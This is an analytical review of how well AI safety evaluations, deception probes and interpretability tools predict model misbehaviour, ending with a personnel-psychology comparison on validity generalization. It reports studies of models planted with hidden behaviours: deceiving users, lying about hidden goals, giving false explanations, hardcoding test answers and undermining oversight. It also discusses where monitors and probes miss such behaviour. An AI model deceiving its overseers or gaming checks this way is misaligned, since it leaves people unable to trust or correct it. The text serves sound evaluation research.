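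Petri's overall score adds almost nothing to WildChat's for ranking these 11 models. If Petri adds anything, it must be in the details lost by averaging its results into one score.

Researchers could separate the two readings by regrading the Petri transcripts with a judge from a company that made none of the models. The judge would give one score for ordinary faults and another for high-stakes behavior such as deception or undermining oversight. If WildChat measures a broad trait, its ranking of the models should also match their high-stakes scores. If both tests measure general quality, the WildChat ranking should match the scores for ordinary faults much better than the high-stakes scores.

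The high-stakes score might be noisy, because serious failures are rarer. The researchers should check how well scores from two halves of the scenarios agree. If the score's reliability were 0.50, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.71. They would also need more models, because with only 11 models, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.60.

An experiment on a single model would avoid the shortage. A developer could train several copies to invent fewer facts and comply less readily in ordinary chats, without training them on anything like Petri's scenarios. The copies would share the original's developer and nearly match its capability. If they also deceived and undermined oversight less often in Petri's scenarios, that would be evidence for the broad trait. If Petri's overall score improved only because the ordinary faults became rarer, the more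 cautious reading would be right, and a good Petri score would be weak evidence about high-stakes behavior.

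## What probes and interpretability tools add to the transcript

Benchmarks and audits score only what a model writes and does. Interpretability tools also use the computations inside the model, which might reveal something that is concealed in its text. They add predictive value only if they provide information that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. In studies from 2026, they did so mainly when the transcript contained false information or left out something relevant. They added little or nothing when the model explained itself truthfully or the cause of its behavior was visible in the prompt.

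### How the tools work

The small classifier in a probe is often a logistic regression. It works on the activations of single tokens (words or parts of words), each of which has a list of activations at every layer, usually thousands of numbers long:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Fitting the probe means finding weights that give high probabilities to the deceptive examples and low ones to the honest examples.

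To score a new transcript, a team can average the activations over all tokens, use only the last token, or score every token and keep the highest score. It then needs a threshold for flagging transcripts, such as the score that only 1% of harmless transcripts exceed. This threshold is easy to set incorrectly. In *Did you lie?*, an AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reran a deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. After they fixed an error in how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

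A probe may need only a few examples of real misbehavior, which are often scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for dishonesty with only 1 to 10 dishonest examples. Using all 340 honest examples, instead of an equal number of each kind, raised the best probes' AUROC by 0.055 on average. In a spam detection task, adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse.

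A sparse autoencoder is trained without labeled examples of the behavior. It learns to convert each list of activations into a much longer list of features and to rebuild the activations from those features. Nearly all the features are zero for any given token. Researchers hope each feature matches one concept. A language model usually writes a short description of each feature, so an auditor sees a phrase like "AI governance" instead of raw numbers.

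Gradient attribution estimates which parts of the input a decision depends on. It scores each input word by how much the model's odds of giving one answer over another would change if the numbers representing that word changed slightly.

### The same evidence, with and without the tool

A fair test of what a tool adds gives two predictors the same transcripts and the same number of queries to the model, and gives only one of them the tool's output. The predictor without the tool must also have a real chance to get the answer out of the model by prompting. Otherwise, the comparison suffers from what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder, where a tool appears to reveal something internal but only draws out what a better prompt would have.

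Suppose an auditor changes a model's activations to make it more candid, and the model admits that it favors one company's products. Access to the activations helped the auditor only if the model would not have made the same admission when asked directly.

Unequal training can also favor the tool. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests whether a probe can detect when one AI agent is about to give another a secret. The probe was trained on labeled examples, while the main text monitor was a language model given no examples and an untuned prompt. The paper lists this mismatch among its main limitations.

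### Pando's hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to control how much a model reveals about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case listed ten facts, such as the car's color and year, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models had no training in explaining their decisions. Another third learned to give the true reason, and the rest learned to give a confident false reason based on facts the rule did not use.

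An automated agent received ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. GPT-5.1 guessed the rule behind the decisions, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to the new cases. Some agents also received a tool's output for the same ten cases. The table gives the percentage of new decisions each agent predicted correctly.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
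|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a gradient-based method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanations were true, no tool did better than reading them. When explanations were absent or false, the gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The other tools made little difference, including the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if the model stopped there.

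The middle column shows that the tools could not replace a true explanation. It does not show whether relevance patching could have helped an agent that already had one, because no agent in this comparison had both the explanations and a tool's output.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the gradient methods. It shows the results of a program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without access to the model's internals. When the explanations were false, the program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It had an advantage over a real auditor, who wouldn't know what form the hidden rule takes. But its result suggests that better analysis of the visible decisions could have produced some of the same gain.

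The tools were most useful when evidence was scarce. With only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching outperformed the agent without extra information by about 10 points when true explanations weren't available. The gap shrank as the number of decisions grew. A team that can query a model thousands of times should therefore expect less from such a tool than one that can query it only a few times.

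Zhong and colleagues also examined why the gradient methods worked better than the others. They used each tool's output to score each fact. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores came from whether the rule used the fact. With the logit lens, 2% came from whether the rule used the fact and 47% came from which fact it was. The logit lens mostly detected that the input mentioned a car's color, whether or not the color affected the decision.

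Some of the negative results may be specific to these models. Wang and colleagues found that Pando's fine-tuning had damaged the models. A sample of 80 scored 86% as high on chat quality as the original Gemma model. When they retrained these 80 with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens might do better on undamaged models.

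### AuditBench's hidden behaviors

Pando's agents knew which decisions they had to predict, whereas the investigator in *AuditBench* has to discover what is wrong with a model. Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant the behaviors and two to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

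With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools used prompting instead of the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them, and gave the investigator the results, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Internal tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered its success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. A tool that changed the model's activations to make it more honest did the most harm, cutting overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

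The comparison with the best prompting tools was not quite even, because the second model's work didn't count toward the investigator's limit of 25,000 tokens. Without the second model, the same prompting techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The study tested each tool separately, so it measured what internal tools add to chat but not what they add to the best prompting.

An investigator can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One hidden behavior was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, features about AI regulation helped the investigator discover a model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two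 of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16 each.

*AuditBench* calls this problem the "tool-to-agent gap". A stronger investigator would probably learn more from the internal tools, but it might also learn more from chat, so the tools' added value could rise or fall.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviors that arose naturally. Its system, CHIVE, finds surprising behavior in a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code containing a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. After CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

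Each edit provides a test question about whether that change to the prompt would change the behavior. CHIVE has already made the change and measured the result, so the answer is yes if the rate of the behavior moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. Guessing is hard because the edits that had little effect were also ones CHIVE had selected as worth testing.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five calls to one of three interpretability tools. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in plain text). None of them improved the predictions for either model tested.

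This negative result is convincing because the researchers tried hard to make the tools work. They repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings. They had also helped develop activation oracles, so they were unlikely to be biased against the tools.

The tools' output changed some predictions, but the improvements and mistakes canceled out. The output nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but it rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output described a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

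A related experiment tested whether models have useful private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as its own. If a model has access to internal information that an outsider lacks, this training didn't teach it to use it.

CHIVE didn't test gradient attribution, the method that helped in Pando and the one most directly concerned with how changes to the input affect the output. It also excluded methods that alter activations, since these come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so it is unclear how much any tool could have improved the predictions.

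### Why planted behaviors are easier to detect

The three tools in CHIVE's test had all helped auditors find planted behaviors in earlier studies. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations. For example, when a model has been trained to keep a secret word, the word can appear in its activations at the start of a reply even though nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor only has to look for concepts that are missing from the conversation. In CHIVE's natural cases, a feature of the prompt causes the behavior, and anyone reading the transcript can already see that feature. The predictor needs to know whether it affects the behavior, and the tools seldom show this.

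Szablewski and colleagues' experiments support this explanation because they varied only the training while keeping the strength of each quirk roughly constant. One method added the quirk to examples used in the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behavior might arise. An activation oracle identified the quirk in only 10.8% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. The rate fell to 5.6% on models that had learned the quirk by imitating a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suggest that these models learn from ordinary-looking replies, so they don't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

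The tools also generally worked best when comparing a model with a version from before the quirk was added. Auditors of real models often have no such version.

Defenders of interpretability tools often argue that the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them, a benefit CHIVE wouldn't detect. Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that interpretability tools need to be compared with a text-only baseline even when they are used only to propose explanations.

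Success on planted behaviors is therefore weak evidence that a tool will help with natural ones. However, CHIVE selects behaviors whose causes researchers can find by editing the prompt, which may favor the transcript-only baseline. An unstated motive, such as a suspicion of being tested, could leave fewer clues in the text.

### Telling a lie from an honest denial

The best evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research group FAR.AI. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts labeled by whether the model's final answer contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. Some probes were simple weighted sums, while others could combine information from many tokens and several layers.

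On two benchmarks of harmful actions by agents, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The monitors were language models that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

These differences are small, but the gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. On the agent where probes had their largest lead, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The comparison at this low rate is more useful for a team that can review only a small share of what an agent does.

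The monitors were only prompted, while the probes were trained on a huge labeled dataset. Fine-tuning a monitor on the same data might have closed the gap. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best open models because the companies' systems blocked many of the requests. The study compared each probe with each monitor separately, so it doesn't show how much a probe would add to a monitor.

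Another comparison in the study does isolate what the internal signal adds. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had it, so only that model was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts didn't show which model was lying, so a text monitor could only guess. A probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate.

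However, a simpler method provides much of this information. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, while the median for their most complex probe was 0.908. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities but no labeled data or activations. A team with that access should include it in the baseline.

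The hidden-goal tests also used only lies that a monitor had detected by reading the model's reasoning, so an auditor who could read that reasoning would have had little need for the probe. The results are most relevant to auditors who can't see a model's reasoning, and they don't show whether probes can detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

Cooney and colleagues had earlier trained seven of these eight kinds of model, and their probes did much worse. One probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie, but only 0.52 on models trained to lie, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the drop in accuracy was partly due to a threshold that had been set on ordinary conversations and didn't suit the new ones. A language model that read the models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only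 cases where the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which gave it an advantage.

FAR.AI's larger training set and more complex probes probably help explain its better results on nearly the same models. The difference between the studies also suggests that one team's probe results are weak evidence of how well another team's probe could perform.

### A high AUROC with few detections

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most of the deception at the threshold a team would use. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports to users about everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms were acceptable.

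| False positive rate | Deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

These figures are compatible because an AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, about 2% of harmless cases score higher than a deceptive one. If most deceptive cases rank just below the top 1% or 2% of harmless ones, a strict threshold will miss them and a slightly looser one will catch them.

In the earlier example of 40 deceptive conversations in 100,000, the strict threshold would catch about 8 and raise 1,000 false alarms. The loosest would catch all 40 but raise about 5,000. The real number of false alarms could be higher, because the study measured false alarms per turn and detections per run, and a run has many turns. The strict threshold's 18.9% detection rate is also based on only 37 deceptive runs, of which it caught 7, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to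 34%.

The researchers ran the finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied the probe to that model's activations, because outsiders can't access the activations of the Gemini agents that made the false claims. The probe therefore analyzed only the text, and it could not have detected information that was in Gemini's activations but not in the transcripts. This may still be a good way to monitor agents, but the study didn't compare it with a language model that simply read the same transcripts.

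### When to expect a gain

A team can estimate how much an internal tool could add by checking how often the model's written reasoning reveals the behavior. Wang and colleagues did this with 163 medical models they had trained to be biased by a patient's race, age or gender. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, the more successful an auditor was without internal tools (a rank correlation of 0.79).

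The same experiment shows that a tool's value can vary with the behavior being audited, even when the training methods and the auditor stay the same. All three internal tools helped the auditor discover racial bias. For age bias, changing the model's activations to make it more honest lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

If a model's reasoning is available and usually truthful, a team should expect an internal tool to add little, and should test it against a monitor that reads that reasoning. A probe is more worth trying when the reasoning is hidden, as in FAR.AI's test, or when a model's explanations are unreliable and there are few examples of its behavior, as in Pando. When something in the prompt causes a natural behavior, CHIVE's results suggest running a few experiments with edited prompts instead.

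A probe that adds no accuracy may still be worth using as a first stage because it takes little compute, as with the Gemini probes. If future models write down less of their reasoning, text monitors will have less to work with, and the same probe could begin to add accuracy. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison for each new model, running their best text monitor with and without the probe on the same labeled cases.

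## Whether a validity result carries over to other models and settings

Each study of an AI signal covers particular models, tasks and users. A team that wants to use the signal elsewhere has to decide whether to trust the old result or run a new study. Personnel psychologists have argued over the same choice since the 1970s, because a new study at every workplace is expensive and often too small to give a clear answer. They disagree mainly about how much of the variation in results between studies is real.

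### How much studies differ by chance

Until the late 1970s, most personnel psychologists believed that a hiring test's validity depended on the job and site. Edwin Ghiselli, who compiled decades of results, found that the same test could predict performance well at one company and poorly at another, even for what looked like the same job. He accepted that chance explained some of the variation but attributed much of it to real differences between workplaces. On this view, known as situational specificity, an employer needs a new study for every new use of a test.

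In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter replied that most of the variation was statistical noise. Their alternative, validity generalization, holds that a validity found in some settings applies in others without a new local study. They pointed to the size of the studies, which Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put at 40 to 70 employees in most cases. If a test's true correlation with performance is r, chance alone makes the results of studies with N people vary with a standard deviation of about:

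SD = (1 − r²) / √(N − 1)

With a true correlation of 0.25 and 68 people, the standard error is 0.94/8.19, or about 0.11. Most studies would find correlations between roughly 0.03 and 0.47, even if the test worked equally well everywhere. Only a little over half of them would be statistically significant. An employer who read two of these reports could easily conclude that the test works at one site and fails at the other.

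*Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) describes a way to check whether differences between workplaces cause validity results to vary. If they do, repeated studies in one workplace should agree. Two projects found that results from a single workplace varied about as much as results from different workplaces. In three other projects, one research team used the same tests and performance measures in many organizations, and on average, noise accounted for all of the variation.

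In the large database that Schmidt and colleagues reanalyzed, better calculations raised the estimated share of variation across studies due to statistical artifacts from 70% to 82%. These artifacts include chance, as well as differences between studies in measurement error and range restriction. The researchers suspected that artifacts they couldn't correct for explained the rest.

Studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service used to refer people to jobs, offer a way to check this argument on a single test. If chance causes much of the variation, larger studies should agree more closely. *GATB Validities*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 review of the test, covers 755 studies. The test's cognitive score had a correlation between 0.21 and 0.30 in 27% of all the studies, but in 52% of the 33 studies with more than 300 people.

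The same data are consistent with real differences in validity between studies. The 515 older studies had about 75 workers each, and their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15. Chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11, which accounts for only half of the variance. Chance also accounts for about half of the variance in the 264 newer studies, which were about twice as large. The remaining standard deviation is roughly 0.10 in the older studies and 0.08 in the newer ones. Other artifacts explain some of this, but the correlation clearly also depends on which outcome is predicted. In the largest group of jobs, the cognitive score correlated 0.23 with supervisors' ratings and 0.35 with success in training.

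### Objections to validity generalization

James, Mulaik and Demaree (1986), in *A note on validity generalization procedures*, objected to inferring that validity is the same everywhere because chance explains most of the variation between studies. Chance would explain most of it if validity were constant, but it can also do so when validity varies. Suppose a test's true validity averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between workplaces. In studies of 68 people, chance would still account for two-thirds of the variance, yet the true validity would be below 0.15 in a tenth of workplaces and above 0.35 in another tenth.

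James, Mulaik and colleagues (1992), in *Validity Generalization in the Context of Situational Models*, questioned the assumption that statistical artifacts, such as unreliable ratings, are unrelated to real differences between workplaces. Suppose close supervision makes workers perform alike. Ability then matters less to performance, and ratings become less reliable because workers are harder to tell apart. An analyst who attributes the lower correlation between ability and ratings to unreliable ratings will remove a real difference between workplaces along with the artifact.

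Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1988) replied to the 1986 critique in *Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity*. They argued that the critique ignored most of the published evidence and had no implications for how employers use such findings. This is a fair defense of the weaker claim that a cognitive test will have some useful validity in most new workplaces. The critique's objections are more damaging to the stronger claim that the test's validity is practically the same in all of them.

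The National Research Council's committee found that the GATB's validity had declined over time. The cognitive score's average correlation fell from 0.25 in the older studies to 0.21 in the newer ones, and the score for coordination and dexterity fell from 0.25 to 0.13. The committee checked whether the newer studies had used different outcomes or covered a different mix of jobs, but 83% of the studies in each set measured performance on the job, and validity had fallen within the same groups of jobs. The newer studies had no written reports, so the committee had no good way to look for other causes. Its final estimate of the test's validity in new jobs was lower than the one the Employment Service had proposed.

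### What each method adds to cognitive ability

If validities carry over, researchers can pool them and compare hiring methods for jobs in general. Schmidt and Hunter did this for 85 years of research. They took cognitive ability as the baseline, with a validity of 0.51, and calculated how much each of 18 other methods would add to it. The table gives the gains for 14 of them, measured as increases in the correlation, not in R².

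| Method | Validity alone | Validity with cognitive ability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness tests | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Peer ratings | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Reference checks | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
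| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Assessment centers | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Interests | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Handwriting analysis | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Integrity tests predict less well alone than work samples do, but they add more predictive value beyond cognitive ability because they are uncorrelated with it. Work samples have a correlation of 0.38 with cognitive ability. Biographical data predict better alone than reference checks but add almost nothing beyond cognitive ability, and their correlation with it, inferred from the figures, is about 0.50.

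Every gain in the table depends on the baseline's validity of 0.51. That figure is an estimate for jobs of medium complexity, corrected for unreliable performance ratings and for range restriction, rather than an observed correlation. The correction for range restriction later proved to be the weak point.

### A correction from the wrong studies

Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised these estimates in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the revision for employers. To correct for range restriction, a researcher needs to know how much more test scores vary among applicants than among employees. This usually comes from predictive studies, in which applicants take the test and some of them are hired. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, which means researchers tested current employees. Earlier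 researchers had applied the average correction from the predictive studies to every study.

This inflates validity because most of those employees were hired for reasons other than their test scores. Suppose an employer hires the better half of its applicants. If it chooses them by test score, the standard deviation of scores among those hired falls to 60% of that among applicants. If it chooses them by an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 92%. Applying the first group's correction to the second group would raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.39, when the correct value is about 0.27.

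Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they had no sound estimate of the restriction, and they used newer data for some methods. In the table below, the spread is the standard deviation of true validity between settings. A tenth of settings should fall below the low-end figure.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Spread between settings | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
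| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Biographical data (scored by weights fitted to data) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness tests | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

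The spread in validity matters as much as the average to anyone choosing a hiring method for one workplace. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but the middle 80% of their values runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues note that a cautious employer might prefer biographical data, which have a slightly lower average but a higher low end. They suggest that the spreads are wide because a label such as "structured interview" covers many different procedures, some employers design theirs badly, and studies often don't report which aspects of performance they measured.

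The revision also reduced what cognitive ability adds to other methods. Sackett and colleagues combined it with five other methods, including structured interviews and integrity tests. Leaving cognitive ability out lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old validities, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Its contribution fell to a quarter of its earlier size, partly because of the changed correction and partly because of newer data and adjusted correlations between the methods. An article from SIOP, the field's professional society, quotes their suggestion that structured interviews could now replace cognitive ability as the baseline for judging other methods.

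Studies from this century give an even lower validity for cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples with 40,740 people, puts it at 0.22, with a spread of 0.11. Sackett and colleagues mention the smaller role of manufacturing and the greater importance of teamwork as possible reasons for the decline, but neither has direct support yet.

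### The critics' replies

Several psychologists rejected the revision, most of them because of how it changed the validity estimate for cognitive ability. Much of the disagreement is about the ratio of applicants' to employees' standard deviations in the GATB studies. The table shows how the estimate varies with this ratio. Each estimate is the raw correlation of 0.25, corrected first for performance ratings with a reliability of 0.60 and then for range restriction, using the formula given earlier.

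| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction assumed | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Sackett and colleagues' analysis of the newer GATB studies | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| A 2019 reanalysis of the older GATB reports, reduced by 10% | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| Hunter's original ratio, reduced by 10% | 1.35 | 0.42 |
| Hunter's original ratio | 1.50 | 0.46 |

Nobody had recorded applicants' scores in these studies, so Hunter pooled employees from many jobs and treated them as the applicants for each job. The 10% reduction allows for the smaller differences among people who apply for a particular job than among workers in general.

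Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the revision ignored available data. The GATB manual reports a standard deviation for every sample, and many are well below that of the working population. They consider Hunter's ratio sound and say that even reducing it by 10% would be more accurate than making no correction. They also reject the principle of preferring low estimates when in doubt, because a deliberately conservative estimate is biased.

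Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that restriction may have occurred even when information about it is missing. They recommend estimating applicants' standard deviations from national norms and adjusting them downward. A critique by Oh, Le and Roth describes conditions in which restriction is substantial among current employees. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, gives a reason to expect such conditions. Employers select for ability indirectly whenever they consider education or hold interviews, and people tend to move into jobs that match their ability.

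Kulikowski also points out that the old and new estimates cover different jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, and their estimates ranged from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.58 for professional and managerial ones. The revision pooled all levels of complexity, so part of the drop from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from the different mix of jobs rather than from range restriction. In the table above, the estimate for all jobs together is 0.46 using Hunter's ratio.

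In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) repeated Hunter's method on the newer GATB studies and estimated that the applicants' standard deviation was only 6% larger than the employees'. They also cite a 1984 meta-analysis in which cognitive tests had an average raw validity of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the employer didn't use the test to choose, and 0.26 among applicants when it did. We would expect this pattern if range restriction is strongest where employers hire by the test.

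Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied to Oh, Le and Roth in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*. They accept that researchers should correct for range restriction when they know its size, but they think strong restriction is uncommon among current employees. Strong restriction requires the test to correlate about 0.70 or more with whatever the employer originally used to hire people, and different kinds of selection methods rarely correlate above 0.50.

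Sackett and colleagues have the better case on the main point, because nothing justifies applying a correction from one kind of study to another. The critics are right that zero range restriction is also an assumption, and probably a slightly wrong one. For the older GATB studies, a figure in the upper 0.30s seems more likely than either side's estimate. The dispute continues, and in 2025 six of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues).

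The choice of outcome can matter more than any of these corrections. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites a US Army project in which cognitive ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues agree that their own results apply only to ratings of overall performance.

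### What counts as a new setting for an AI signal

Psychologists needed hundreds of studies to estimate how much a test's validity varies between workplaces. Most AI signals have only one or two studies, too few to estimate this variation, so nobody can yet claim validity generalization for a deception probe or a scheming test. A team has to judge from the details whether its case is similar enough to the one studied for the result to carry over.

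A new model family is the clearest example of a new setting, especially for a probe. A probe's weights apply to one model's activations, so a team has to train a new probe for a model with a different design, and only the method carries over. "Deception probe", like "structured interview", is a label for many versions of a method. The validity of structured interviews varies widely, which is a warning that the validity of deception probes may too. FAR.AI and AISI got very different results from their own probes on nearly the same models. A benchmark has the advantage that its questions stay the same, although a newer model may have seen them in training.

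A new training method can affect whether a validity result carries over, even within the same model family. When researchers changed only how they planted a quirk in a model, the quirk became much harder to find with interpretability tools. The most worrying change is training that rewards a model for scoring well on the signal or on something similar. Psychologists have a comparable concern about personality tests, because job applicants have much more reason to fake their answers than current employees do. A probe validated on models that weren't trained against it may not work on models that were, just as a personality test validated on current employees may not work on applicants.

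A signal can stay as accurate as before in a new user population and still stop being worth using if bad transcripts are rarer there. In the earlier monitoring example, 6.5% of the improved monitor's flags were correct when 100 in 100,000 transcripts were bad. If the developer launches the model in a market where only 20 in 100,000 are bad, that share falls to 1.4%. A team that needs at least 5% of flags to be correct should use the monitor in the first market but not in the second, at least not with the same cut-off.

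Giving a model new tools changes the outcome a signal has to predict. A model that can send email or edit files can do harm in ways that a chat model can't, and a signal validated on chats may not predict those harms. Forecasts from WildChat, for example, were much worse for misbehavior typical of agents. Validity can differ even between outcomes that seem closely related, as the GATB's different correlations with training success and job performance show.

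A claim about incremental validity is harder to carry over than one about validity, because the new team's baseline must also be similar to the original team's.

Sackett's argument also applies to corrections for models that developers decided not to release. If a developer withholds models because of their scores on a refusal benchmark, the range of scores on a new probe that played no part in the decision will usually be restricted much less than the range on the benchmark, so a team should not apply the same correction to both. The exception is a new test that closely resembles the old one. For example, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so if a developer released only the half of its models that did better on one of them, the standard deviation of scores on the other would fall to about 70% of its value across all the models.

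### Relying on an old result

An earlier result is a reasonable guide when the new model comes from the same developer and family, the developer hasn't trained it against the signal, and the users, tools and outcome are about the same. The result is more trustworthy if it has also held up in at least one different setting. A team should also have some idea of why the signal works, since that helps it guess which changes will matter.

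When some of these conditions fail, a team can combine the old results with a small new study. Each source gets a weight of one divided by its variance:

estimate = (m/τ² + r/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Here m is the average correlation in earlier settings, τ is the true spread between settings, r is the correlation in the new study, and s is its standard error. Suppose a signal's correlation averaged 0.40 in earlier settings, and a new study with 68 cases finds 0.10, with a standard error of 0.12. If the true spread between settings is 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.36, and the low new result is probably mostly due to chance. If the spread is 0.15, the estimate is 0.22. The formula assumes that the new setting is typical, so it doesn't suit a model that differs from all earlier ones in some important way.

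Without many earlier studies, τ is a guess. The standard deviations in the hiring table, from 0.09 to 0.20, are a starting point, but the values for AI could well be higher because models change faster than jobs do. Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for earlier studies in similar situations and not to use a meta-analysis as a substitute for local evidence.

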